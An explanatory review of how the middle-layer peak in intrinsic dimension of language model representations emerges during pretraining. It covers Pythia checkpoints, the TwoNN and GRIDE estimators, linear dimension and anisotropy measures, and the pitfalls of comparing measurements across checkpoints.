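# How the layer-by-layer intrinsic dimension of language models develops during pretraining

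## Layers, checkpoints and the dimension profile of a trained model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The network represents the text as long lists of numbers, which its layers alter one after another. By running thousands of text snippets through a trained model, researchers can estimate how many independent ways the lists at each layer differ from one another. This number is usually small at the first layers, highest in the early-middle to middle layers, and lower after that. An untrained copy of the same network has no such middle-layer peak, so training must produce it. A few developers publish copies of their models from partway through training, which lets researchers check when the peak appears and what else changes in the model around that time.

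### Layers and the residual stream

The models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. This vector is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the mid-sized models that much of this research uses. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector that every layer takes as input and adds to.

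Each layer adds two updates to a token's vector, one from its attention part and one from its feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, while the MLP works on each token's vector alone. Because the updates are added to the vector, it has the same number of entries at every layer, and one can sensibly compare layer 5 with layer 25. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores are converted into probabilities.

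In these models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Most studies therefore represent each sequence by the vector of its last token, the only one with access to the whole sequence. Each sequence gives one point per layer, so ten thousand sequences give a cloud of ten thousand points at each layer. A layer's intrinsic dimension is the dimension of its cloud.

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a text. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm then slightly changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) so that the true next token would have received a higher probability. One such change, computed over a large batch of text, is a training step. Prediction is usually measured by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next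 token, so lower is better. The training objective does not specify grammar, meaning or the number of dimensions at any layer, so the shape of the cloud is a by-product of learning to predict.

### Checkpoints and the suites that publish them

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at a given training step. Researchers can load checkpoints from, for example, steps 1,000 and 100,000, feed both the same sentences, and compare the resulting point clouds.

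Few model families have enough public checkpoints to study this in detail. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) surveys the public families and lists one checkpoint for GPT-2, two for OPT and eight for BLOOM, a multilingual family that runs from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. These counts are for the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family, so some BLOOM models have more. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, also has public training data and intermediate checkpoints.

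Biderman and colleagues built their own family of models, Pythia, for this kind of study. It has eight sizes between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English-language datasets, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. All the models saw their data in the same order. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and training runs for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0 (before training), at the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every 1,000th step from 1,000 to 143,000. The last checkpoint is identical to the finished model, according to the model card for *Pythia-70M*.

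Eleven checkpoints cover the first 512 steps of a Pythia model's training, which is about 1.1 billion tokens, or less than half a percent of the total. From step 1,000 on, neighbouring checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a change that takes a few hundred steps will look like a jump. Most of what researchers know about how the profile develops comes from Pythia, which uses one training recipe and one English dataset, so some of it may be specific to Pythia.

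### Dimension and anisotropy in pictures

If a sheet of paper with ink specks on it is loosely rolled up, locating a speck in the room takes three coordinates, but locating it on the sheet takes only two. The specks therefore have an intrinsic dimension of two, which is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the cloud of points locally, allowing for curvature. Their linear dimension, which counts only straight directions, is three because the roll extends in height, width and depth. The two measures can differ a great deal. Researchers can't see the shape of a cloud of points in 4,096 dimensions, so they estimate its intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours.

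Anisotropy is uneven spread across directions. For example, a cigar-shaped cloud of points has most of its variance along its long axis. Some researchers measure anisotropy as the share of variance along the direction with the most variance. Others use the average cosine similarity between vectors, which is close to 1 when they all point the same way from the origin and close to 0 when their directions are unrelated.

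High anisotropy and low intrinsic dimension can each occur without the other. The cigar is strongly anisotropic, yet it has an intrinsic dimension of three. A long thread wound into a ball spreads almost evenly in every direction but has an intrinsic dimension of one. Trained language models show the same independence. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports the average cosine similarity between last-token representations, a measure of anisotropy. It was around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, and it stayed fairly level across layers, excluding the last. Estimated intrinsic dimension rose through the early layers in all three models.

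### The profile of a finished model

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) give the fullest description of the profile in language models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They studied five open models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. All five have 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so their curves can be compared layer by layer. They used ordinary text from three corpora (novels, Wikipedia articles and a sample of the Pile), in 20-token sequences that could break off mid-sentence. Each estimate used 10,000 sequences, and they repeated it on five separate batches per corpus. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models they tried.

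The intrinsic dimension is of order ten, compared with a width of 4,096. In four of the five models, the peak begins at about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. OPT's peak is later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. These boundaries are approximate because they depend on the convention that a peak ends at the nearest inflection point after its maximum. A second peak follows towards the output, which Cheng and colleagues did not analyse. It is usually smaller than the main peak, but in OLMo it is as high. The profiles of Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters have the same shape, and the peak grows with model size.

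The peak also appears only when the text makes sense. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, dimension stayed low at every layer. This control rules out that a trained network raises the dimension of every input in its middle layers.

Later work partly agrees with these findings. Schulte and Rügamer also find the early rise in their three models, but argue that the estimates cannot be tracking the true intrinsic dimension. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave 28 open models multiple-choice questions and got estimates of roughly 5 to 37. They see a clear hump in the MLP outputs, but the residual stream changes more smoothly, so this is only a partial replication. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, finds a similar scale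 in six smaller models, with the dimension at 1 to 3 percent of the width, but describes the profile as an hourglass, which is narrow in the middle and so does not obviously match the earlier shape.

### What changes at the peak

To find out whether the peak layers do anything special, Cheng and colleagues first compared nearest neighbours across layers. They found each sequence's nearest neighbour at one layer and looked up how that neighbour ranked at another. Nearest neighbours at the peak predicted closeness at the first layer poorly, so by the peak the network has thoroughly rearranged which sequences lie near each other. However, the peak layers of different models predicted each other's neighbours well. Some layers outside the peak did too, so Cheng and colleagues suggest that high dimension may be sufficient but not necessary for this similarity.

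They then trained probes, small classifiers that test what information a model's frozen representations carry. Two probes tested for surface features, namely the length of a sentence and which word from a list of 1,000 it contained. Accuracy on length began to fall sharply at the onset of the peak or shortly before. Accuracy on word content dropped after the first few layers and tended to recover after the peak, perhaps because the layers near the output encode concrete words again for the coming prediction. The other three probes needed information about grammar or meaning to detect two swapped neighbouring tokens, two clauses in the wrong order, or a noun or verb replaced by a random word of the same kind. Their accuracy generally rose to a plateau during the peak and stayed there. The probes performed at chance when the labels were randomly reassigned, so they were not simply memorising.

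Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on two practical tasks, telling positive from negative film reviews and toxic from harmless comments. In all five models, the accuracy of linear classifiers converged within the peak in intrinsic dimension and remained high in later layers.

In most of the models the peak covers about fourteen of 32 layers, so a curve that levels off somewhere in the middle of the network will quite likely level off inside the peak. OPT is the better test, because its peak is narrower and comes some ten layers later, and the probes for grammar and meaning plateau correspondingly late. The selection of tasks is also an issue, since Cheng and colleagues dropped five from the same probing collection. Two gave results that were hard to interpret, and three (verb tense and the number of the subject and of the object) showed ceiling effects across the layers. The team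 suspected that the models were exploiting accidental cues in the data, which is reasonable, but if a probe can detect a property at every layer, the peak does not mark where that property appears.

Cheng and colleagues also computed rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between surprisal and two features of the peak, its height and its onset. Height correlated with surprisal at −0.46 (p = 0.09), which is weak evidence that models with higher peaks predict better. Onset correlated at 0.65 (p = 0.01), so models whose peak starts earlier tend to predict better. The researchers' explanation is that analyzing the input earlier leaves more layers for refining the prediction.

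The abstract's claim that onset "strongly" predicts performance overstates this result. Each of the fifteen points pairs one of five models with one corpus, and the three points for each model are hardly independent because they share the same weights. OPT has the three latest onsets. If its three points also had the three highest surprisals, the coefficient would be about 0.48 even with no relation among the other twelve.

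The relationship between dimension and surprisal can change sign when dimension is measured differently. *Intrinsic dimension of prompts in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that higher dimension goes with higher surprisal. It measures the dimension of the tokens within a single prompt, while Cheng and colleagues used the last tokens of thousands of separate sequences, so the two results do not conflict.

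### The peak or the valley after it

In an earlier study, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found a similar early peak in transformers for proteins and images, but concluded that semantic information is best expressed in the low-dimensional layers that follow it. They tested this by counting how many of each item's nearest neighbours at a given layer shared its label. Diego Doimo and Alessandro Laio co-wrote both papers.

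In the protein models, dimension peaked at about 20 to 32, depending on model size, and then fell to between 5 and 7. In those low-dimension layers, about 80 percent of a protein's neighbours were its distant evolutionary relatives, compared with 40 percent at the last hidden layer. In the image models, neighbours agreed most on the object's category about 40 percent of the way through the network, where the two larger models have a dip in dimension. The evidence for text was thin, and Valeriani and colleagues called it preliminary. In Llama-2-70B, on one dataset of film-review sentences, neighbours agreed most on sentiment at the first dip, about 30 percent of the way through the network.

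Cheng and colleagues offer two differences of method as a partial explanation. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sequence instead of taking the last one, and they used nearest neighbours where Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier. The second difference could plausibly explain much of the discrepancy. A trained classifier can pick out the few directions that separate positive from negative reviews and ignore the rest. Distance to a neighbour counts every direction, so in a high-dimensional cloud the irrelevant variation can outweigh the relevant part. A trained classifier could therefore detect sentiment at the peak, while sentiment might determine which vectors are neighbours only after the other variation has shrunk.

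On that reading, the two groups disagree less than they seem to. Valeriani and colleagues also saw the protein signal grow during the peak, before it reached its maximum in the valley. The probes of Cheng and colleagues perform little or no worse after the peak, so the valley layers of text models hold the information as well. The groups still disagree about whether the expansion or the compression after it is the essential step. Neither paper runs both a trained probe and a nearest-neighbour count on the same layers of the same text model, which would help to settle the question.

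## Measuring intrinsic dimension and anisotropy at a checkpoint

Several measurement choices can raise or lower the dimensions in a profile. If one of these choices differs between two checkpoints, the resulting difference can look like something the model learned.

### From texts to clouds of points

Researchers first choose a set of texts to use at every checkpoint, because the measured dimension depends on the input. Cheng and colleagues got lower values on novels than on Wikipedia or the Pile. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues controlled the variety of the texts directly by generating 17-word sentences from a template with twelve variable slots, each with its own list of 50 words. They then tied neighbouring slots together, so that a sentence had only six, four or three independent choices. In trained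 models, more independent choices meant a higher dimension at every layer.

The estimate therefore responds to real variety in the texts, but it does not equal the number of choices. In trained Pythia models, the estimate for twelve choices was about 25 higher than the estimate for three, so it was above 25 in total. A slot with 50 possible words evidently need not correspond to one coordinate. Lee and colleagues also point out that a finite set of texts is not literally a continuous surface. The estimate is the dimension that such a surface would have if the points had come from one.

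The researchers then run each text through the checkpoint without changing its weights, and save the last token's residual-stream vector after every layer. To estimate intrinsic dimension, they compute the distances between the vectors at each layer. To estimate linear dimension, they compute the vectors' covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The estimators below turn the distances or the matrix into a single number per layer. Repeating the procedure on fresh samples of text shows how much that number varies by chance.

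### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, the most common estimator of intrinsic dimension. TwoNN uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and computes their ratio μ = r₂ / r₁. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the two neighbours tend to be almost equally far away and μ is close to 1. In low dimensions, μ is often much larger.

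The exact relationship follows from a short argument. Suppose the points around a given point are spread evenly over a surface of d dimensions, and draw a ball around that point that just reaches its second neighbour. Only the first neighbour lies inside the ball, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so a ball with a radius m times smaller has only m^(−d) of the volume. This fraction is the chance that the first neighbour falls inside the smaller ball, and therefore the chance that μ is greater than m. Subtracting it from 1 gives the cumulative distribution of μ:

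F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

Facco and colleagues derive this formula slightly less directly, from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. The formula does not include the density of the points, because packing them more tightly shrinks r₁ and r₂ by the same factor. The density only needs to be roughly constant out to the second neighbour.

To estimate d, one can look for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. The derivative of F gives the probability density d · μ^(−d−1), so for N independent ratios the log-likelihood is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μ. It is highest where its derivative with respect to d, N/d − Σ ln μ, equals zero. This gives the maximum-likelihood estimate:

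d = N / Σ ln μ

If five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.08 and 1.04, the natural logarithms of those ratios are about 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.077 and 0.039. These add up to 0.280, so the estimated dimension is 5 / 0.280, or about 18.

Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) derive a confidence interval for the estimate in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, and for these five ratios the 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 37. They also replace N with N − 1 to remove a small bias, which lowers the estimate here from 18 to 14 but makes no practical difference with thousands of points. With 10,000 points, the standard error is about 1 percent of the estimate. This assumes the ratios are independent, which is not quite true because nearby points share neighbours.

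Other ways of fitting the same distribution give slightly different numbers. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes a shortcut that uses the median ratio, where F equals one half. This gives d = ln 2 / ln μ, or about 14 for the five ratios above. Facco and colleagues plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, which should give a straight line through the origin with slope d. They leave out the largest 10 percent of the ratios because a few outliers can tilt the line. Leaving them out made little difference for a 14-dimensional cube (14.09 with all the points, 13.91 without the outliers) and none for a rolled-up sheet (2.01 both times), but it changed the estimate for a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme values from 6.05 to 22.16. Two studies using TwoNN can therefore disagree somewhat on the same data if one fits a line and the other maximises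 the likelihood.

### GRIDE and the choice of scale

TwoNN uses the closest neighbours, so it measures the cloud at the smallest scale the sample allows, where noise can dominate. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space and added a little random noise to all three coordinates. The spiral's true dimension was 1, since one number fixes a point's position along it. TwoNN returned 2.99 because the noise had spread the points in all three directions at the distance of the nearest neighbours.

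They proposed GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, to measure dimension at larger scales. It replaces r₂ / r₁ with the ratio of the distance to the 2k-th neighbour to the distance to the k-th. Where points are spread evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^d, so reaching twice as many neighbours means going about 2^(1/d) times as far. In ten dimensions, for example, the 64th neighbour is only about 7 percent farther away than the 32nd. The exact distribution of the ratio is

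f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) · μ^(d(2k−1)+1)]

where B is the beta function, which is just a constant once k is fixed. With k = 1 the formula reduces to TwoNN. For larger k, no simple formula for d is available, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable.

Denti and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of 50,000 points from a two-dimensional cloud, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 in a third direction. The estimate was 2.85 when the neighbours were about 0.01 away, and fell to about 2.1 at a distance of 0.08, close to the true value of 2.

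A large k requires the density to be roughly even out to the 2k-th neighbour, and the neighbourhood may be so wide that the surface bends within it. *DADApy*, a paper on a software package for such estimates, gives the example of a spiral that is one-dimensional at small scales but two-dimensional at larger ones.

The usual solution is to compute the estimate for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and look for a plateau, a range of k over which the estimate barely changes. Cheng and colleagues found the plateau by eye and used the same k for all layers of a given model on a given corpus. For fully trained models on ordinary text, they chose values of k from 16 to 128, most often 32. Halving or doubling k changed the estimates very little and preserved the shape of the profile.

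### Linear dimension

Linear measures start from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on in descending order. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the cloud along one of them. For example, a cloud with eigenvalues 6, 2, 1 and 1 has a total variance of 10.

A PCA cutoff is the number of directions needed to hold a fixed share of the variance. Lee and colleagues set the share at 99 percent, which takes all four directions in this example. A 90 percent cutoff would take three. The participation ratio avoids the threshold by weighting directions according to their variance:

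participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

In the example, the ratio is 10² / (36 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 100 / 42, or about 2.4. It equals the number of directions when all the variances are equal, and falls to 1 when a single direction has all the variance.

Effective rank is exp(−Σ p ln p), the exponential of the entropy of the shares p, where each share is an eigenvalue divided by the total. Here the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the effective rank is about 3.0. RankMe, which some checkpoint studies report instead of an intrinsic dimension, has the same form, but its original version computes the shares from the singular values of the data matrix. If the data are centred, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The square roots are less uneven than the eigenvalues, so the same cloud gives a higher value of about 3.7. Some researchers compute RankMe from eigenvalues, so two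 papers' numbers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

The eigenvalue decay exponent, usually written α, describes how quickly the variances shrink with rank. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), a plot of log variance against log rank is a straight line with slope −α. With α = 1 the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth, so a larger α means fewer directions hold most of the variance. For real spectra the plot is rarely straight across all ranks, so the estimate of α depends on the range of ranks used for the fit.

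Linear and intrinsic dimension can differ by far more than they do for a rolled-up sheet of paper. Suppose we pick two angles s and t at random and make a vector from the sines and cosines of s, 2s, 3s and so on up to 25s, and the same for t. The vector has 100 coordinates, but two numbers determine all of them, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. The surface bends so often that it extends equally in all 100 directions: every coordinate has the same variance, and no two are correlated. The participation ratio and the effective rank are therefore both 100, and a 99 percent PCA cutoff gives 99.

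Lee and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real models. Intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, was on the order of ten, while their PCA cutoff gave values on the order of a thousand. The PCA value also grew in proportion to the model's width, whereas intrinsic dimension settled in a low range regardless of width. Cheng and colleagues saw the middle-layer peak grow with model size, but also not in proportion to width.

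The team also computed the participation ratio but declined to interpret it, because for ordinary sentences it was lower than the TwoNN estimate. They argued that this was impossible, since a linear space that contains a cloud of points can't have fewer dimensions than the cloud. But the participation ratio doesn't measure the dimension of that space. For example, a Gaussian cloud with variances 6, 2, 1 and 1 along its four axes has an intrinsic dimension of 4 and a participation ratio of 2.4. A participation ratio below the intrinsic dimension shows that the variance is concentrated in a few directions, not that there is an error. The team's figures support this reading, since the participation ratio corresponded to only 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

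### Anisotropy and the effect of centring

The top variance share is the simplest anisotropy score. It is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all of them, or 6 / 10 = 0.6 in the four-eigenvalue example. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, use it as their main score, and for some models they compare it with the average cosine. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and the score averages this over all pairs:

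average cosine = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j

Both scores can change greatly depending on whether the researchers first centre the cloud by subtracting the mean vector from every vector. For example, if many points are evenly spaced on a horizontal ring of radius 1 whose centre is 10 units directly above the origin, they all lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, and the average cosine is about 0.99. After centring, it is about 0. The top variance share of the centred ring is 0.5, the lowest possible value for a flat shape. Without centring, the same formula would give 0.99, because the distance from the origin would count as variance.

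The average cosine without centring mainly measures how much the vectors have in common. For a large sample, it is almost exactly the squared length of the vectors' average after each is scaled to length 1. Schulte and Rügamer found a value of about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, which means that the vectors share a strong common component. This value does not show whether the differences between the vectors run mostly along one direction. Razzhigaev and colleagues measure that with the top variance share, which they compute after centring the vectors. If one study reports that the average cosine rises during training and another reports that the top variance share does, they may have observed separate changes.

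Centring has no effect on TwoNN or GRIDE, because subtracting the same vector from every point leaves all the distances unchanged.

### What can distort a comparison between checkpoints

The scale k can differ between checkpoints. For Pythia at step 512, Cheng and colleagues used k = 4 on the Pile and on Wikipedia text but k = 32 on the novels. At later checkpoints they used k = 32, except on the Pile at step 64,000, where they used k = 64. Adapting k to the plateau is the recommended practice, but it means the earliest profile is based largely on much smaller neighbourhoods than the later ones. If noise inflates estimates at small k, the dimension at step 512 is probably too high, and the growth after it would be larger than it appears. Their test of halving and doubling k doesn't settle this, because it covered finished models and the difference here is a factor of eight. Reporting the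 estimate for every k at every checkpoint would show how much the choice of k affects the measured growth.

Keeping k fixed doesn't solve the problem either. Noise here means small variation in many directions that hardly matters at a larger scale. It isn't random, because a checkpoint always produces the same vector for the same text. But training can change the size of this variation relative to the main differences between texts, and the estimate at a fixed k would then change even if the large-scale shape of the cloud stayed the same.

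Sample size affects the estimate because it determines how far away the neighbours are. Facco and colleagues sampled a flat plane with slight noise in 20 further directions. TwoNN gave the correct answer of 2 with around 1,000 points, but the estimate rose as they added more, because the neighbours became close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) note in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* that thinning out the sample to measure at larger scales unavoidably adds statistical error, which GRIDE avoids by using all the points.

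In high dimensions, the more serious problem is having too few points. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 2^d times as many points, which is four times as many in two dimensions and about a million times in twenty. In practice, neighbours in a high-dimensional cloud are never very close, which makes the assumption of even density doubtful. Denti and colleagues advise treating estimates in high dimensions as lower bounds. If the true dimension of a layer doubled between two checkpoints, the estimate would probably rise by less than that. The ranking of checkpoints by estimated dimension is therefore more reliable than the size of the difference between them, as long as the number of texts stays the same.

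Agreement between estimators is only limited evidence that their results are accurate. Razzhigaev and colleagues got correlated results from three local methods, and Lee and colleagues got nearly identical results from TwoNN and an older maximum-likelihood method. But these last two methods make the same assumption about how points are spread within a small neighbourhood, so they would tend to be wrong in the same cases.

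Trained transformers often have a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest, which can also distort the result. In vectors with 4,096 unrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, the participation ratio is 4,096. Raising the standard deviation of one coordinate to 100 cuts the ratio to about 2 and raises the top variance share to 0.71, although the other 4,095 coordinates are unchanged. If that coordinate instead stays near 200 in every vector, the average cosine is about 0.9. The effect on TwoNN and GRIDE is harder to predict because it depends on which points become neighbours. A coordinate that grows during training could therefore produce an apparent collapse in linear dimension or a rise in anisotropy by itself. Researchers can check for this by repeating the measurement without the largest coordinates.

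### Which vectors make up the cloud

The choice of vectors can even reverse a result. Shuffling lowered the middle-layer peak in the last-token clouds of Cheng and colleagues. The forum post on single prompts mentioned earlier reports the opposite effect in Llama-3-8B, which Cheng and colleagues also tested. That experiment treated the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 Pile documents as a separate cloud. The profile again peaked in the early to middle layers, but more thorough shuffling raised the peak. Both experiments used GRIDE, so the estimator cannot explain the difference.

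The two clouds capture different kinds of variation. In a cloud of last tokens, each point summarises a whole text, so the dimension reflects how many ways the summaries differ. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model can't combine shuffled words into a meaning, which would leave the summaries fewer ways to differ. In a cloud from a single prompt, the points are the tokens of one document. In normal text these tokens are related through grammar and a common topic, which restricts how their vectors vary. Shuffling weakens those relations, so the vectors can spread in more directions. This explanation fits both results, although neither experiment tests it directly.

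Shuffling can also have opposite effects on two measures of the same cloud. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within their template sentences, the TwoNN estimate for the last-token vectors of trained models fell, while the number of directions needed for 99 percent of the variance rose.

Razzhigaev and colleagues built another kind of cloud from token vectors in Wikipedia text. They shuffled the vectors so that neighbouring tokens would not end up together, and measured them in batches of at least 4,096, so each cloud contains tokens from many contexts instead of one summary per text. For their results over training, they also averaged intrinsic dimension across all the layers of a model. This average can fall while the middle-layer peak rises if the other layers lose enough dimension, so we cannot tell from the average alone whether the peak is growing.

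## How the middle-layer peak grows from an untrained network

Cheng and colleagues report that intrinsic dimension does not peak in the middle layers of untrained transformers. These models can process text and have the same architecture as trained ones, but their weights are random. The architecture therefore cannot produce the peak by itself, though it may still influence where the peak forms during training.

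This evidence has a small gap. Cheng and colleagues list settings for Pythia's checkpoints starting at step 512, so their "untrained" network may be a barely trained one. A peak that existed at step 0 and vanished by step 512 would also fit their curves, though that seems unlikely. In *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, Kim (2026) found no bulge in the middle layers of a network with random weights, but used a linear measure and different vectors.

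The peak needs meaningful input as well as learned weights, since dimension stays low when a trained model processes shuffled text. Valeriani and colleagues found an early peak in protein and image transformers too, so the training data do not have to be language. It is less clear whether the training data need any structure at all. Training a network on shuffled text would help answer that, but Cheng and colleagues gave shuffled text only to models that were already trained.

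### Five checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B

To see the peak develop, Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer of Pythia-6.9B at steps 512, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000, or about 1, 8, 34, 134 and 300 billion tokens. They used the version trained on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. As with the finished models, they took five batches from each of three corpora, so each point on a checkpoint's curve averages fifteen estimates.

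Intrinsic dimension rose at every layer during training, and its profile across layers became more peaked. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the profile reflects structure the model has learned. They plot the values without tabulating them, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

It also gives little information about the timing. The measurements jump from step 512 to step 4,000, nearly eight times as much training, so they would miss a dip before step 1,000 or an abrupt rise soon after it. We can see from five checkpoints that the peak grows, but not whether it grows gradually.

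The earliest curve, at step 512, is also the least certain, because the team mostly used smaller neighbourhoods for it. Smaller neighbourhoods probably raise the estimates, and they could also distort the curve's shape if small-scale noise is stronger in some layers than in others. Comparisons from step 4,000 on are safer because the settings are almost uniform.

Joshi and colleagues also saw a hump emerge during training in the Pythia family, using very different text. Their prompts were addition and multiplication questions in a fixed template, differing only in the two numbers and the operation. The hump appeared in the residual stream, where the same team had found smoother profiles on multiple-choice questions. In the larger models the profile also had a marked low point, so it only partly resembles the curve that Cheng and colleagues found. This result makes it less likely that the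 growth depends on one kind of text, but it doesn't show whether other model families behave like Pythia.

### Peak height and model size

Larger models also have higher peaks, at least within the Pythia family. Cheng and colleagues compared the fully trained models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, which all saw their training data in the same order, removing one source of differences. The peak rose much more from 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters than from 6.9 to 12 billion. Width also increased more over the first step, by 60 percent (from 2,560 to 4,096) compared with 25 percent (from 4,096 to 5,120), but the peak did not rise in proportion to width.

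The team measured the smallest and largest of these models only on Wikipedia text, and there is only one model per size, so the comparison shows the direction of the trend but not a reliable growth rate. The trend resembles the effect of longer training. Larger models and longer-trained ones both tend to predict text better, so peak height might track prediction quality, but Cheng and colleagues found only a weak relation between the two across the five finished models from different families. Although all five were similar in size, Pythia and OPT had the highest peaks, which suggests that the training recipe or architecture also matters.

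The protein models of Valeriani and colleagues span a much wider range of sizes. Their intrinsic dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, so an 86-fold increase in parameters raised the peak by about 60 percent. The low-dimensional layers after the peak had almost the same dimension at every size, so size raised the peak without raising the whole profile. In the image models, the peak rose from 28 in the medium model to 32 in the large one.

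Mabrok found no such growth with model width. The peak intrinsic dimension was about 19 to 22 in all six language models tested, although their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. The six models come from three families, so differences between families could hide a modest effect of size. The range of widths is also narrow, and nearest-neighbour estimators tend to understate differences between high dimensions.

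A smaller size effect appears in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied models where a router sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. After training, intrinsic dimension peaked at 14.1 in the 3.4-billion-parameter model and 15.0 in the 8-billion-parameter model, in both cases a little past the middle of the network (layer 7 of 12 and layer 9 of 16). The difference in height is larger than the sampling error of about 0.2 for 5,000 points, but with only one model per size, something other than size could have caused it.

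### Changes inside the feed-forward blocks

Kim's study covers far more training runs, but it measures vectors inside the MLPs instead. In each MLP, a first matrix expands the residual-stream vector into a longer one, which has 11,008 entries in Qwen2.5-3B. After a nonlinear function, a second matrix turns the result into an update of the same length as the residual-stream vector. Kim wanted a guide to how wide each MLP needs to be, so the study used the long vectors just before the second matrix, for about 100,000 tokens per layer.

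The method applies PCA to these vectors and rebuilds each one from the mean and the top d principal components. A layer's score is the smallest d for which the rebuilt vectors have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals. Dividing the score by the number of entries in the long vector gives the share of its dimensions needed to reach that similarity. Kim calls the score intrinsic dimensionality, but it is a linear dimension because it counts straight directions.

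With random weights, Qwen2.5-3B needs about 91 percent of the components on average to reconstruct its vectors with a cosine of 0.99, and the middle layers do not need more than the others. This is close to the maximum of about 98 percent, which would apply if the vectors had a mean of zero and spread evenly in all directions. Each component would then hold an equal share of the squared length, and a cosine of 0.99 requires keeping about 98 percent of it. The trained model needs only about 61 percent on average, and its middle layers need more than the layers at either end.

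Training therefore lowered this linear dimension in Qwen2.5-3B but raised the intrinsic dimension of Pythia's residual stream at every layer. The two results come from different models and vectors, but both could hold in one model. Random weights can bend a low-dimensional surface until it extends in almost every direction, as in the earlier example with the sines and cosines of two angles. Training could then concentrate the variance in fewer directions while adding independent ways for the vectors to vary.

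Kim tracks training with one number per checkpoint, the standard deviation across layers of the share of its width that each layer needs. This number is 0 when all layers need the same share, and it ranges from about 0.06 to 0.21 in finished models. Kim computed it at five to eight checkpoints in each of 21 training runs, which cover eight Pythia models, five BLOOM models, three OLMo-2 models, Amber-7B, MAP-Neo-7B and three smaller MAP-Neo models.

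The variation across layers grew from the first checkpoint in 20 of the 21 runs, all except a MAP-Neo model with 460 million parameters. If Kim counts every run whose maximum comes after its first checkpoint, about 17 or 18 of the 21 would qualify through random fluctuation alone, so the amount of growth is more informative than the number of runs that showed it. The variation reached maxima of 0.09 to 0.23, depending on model family and size.

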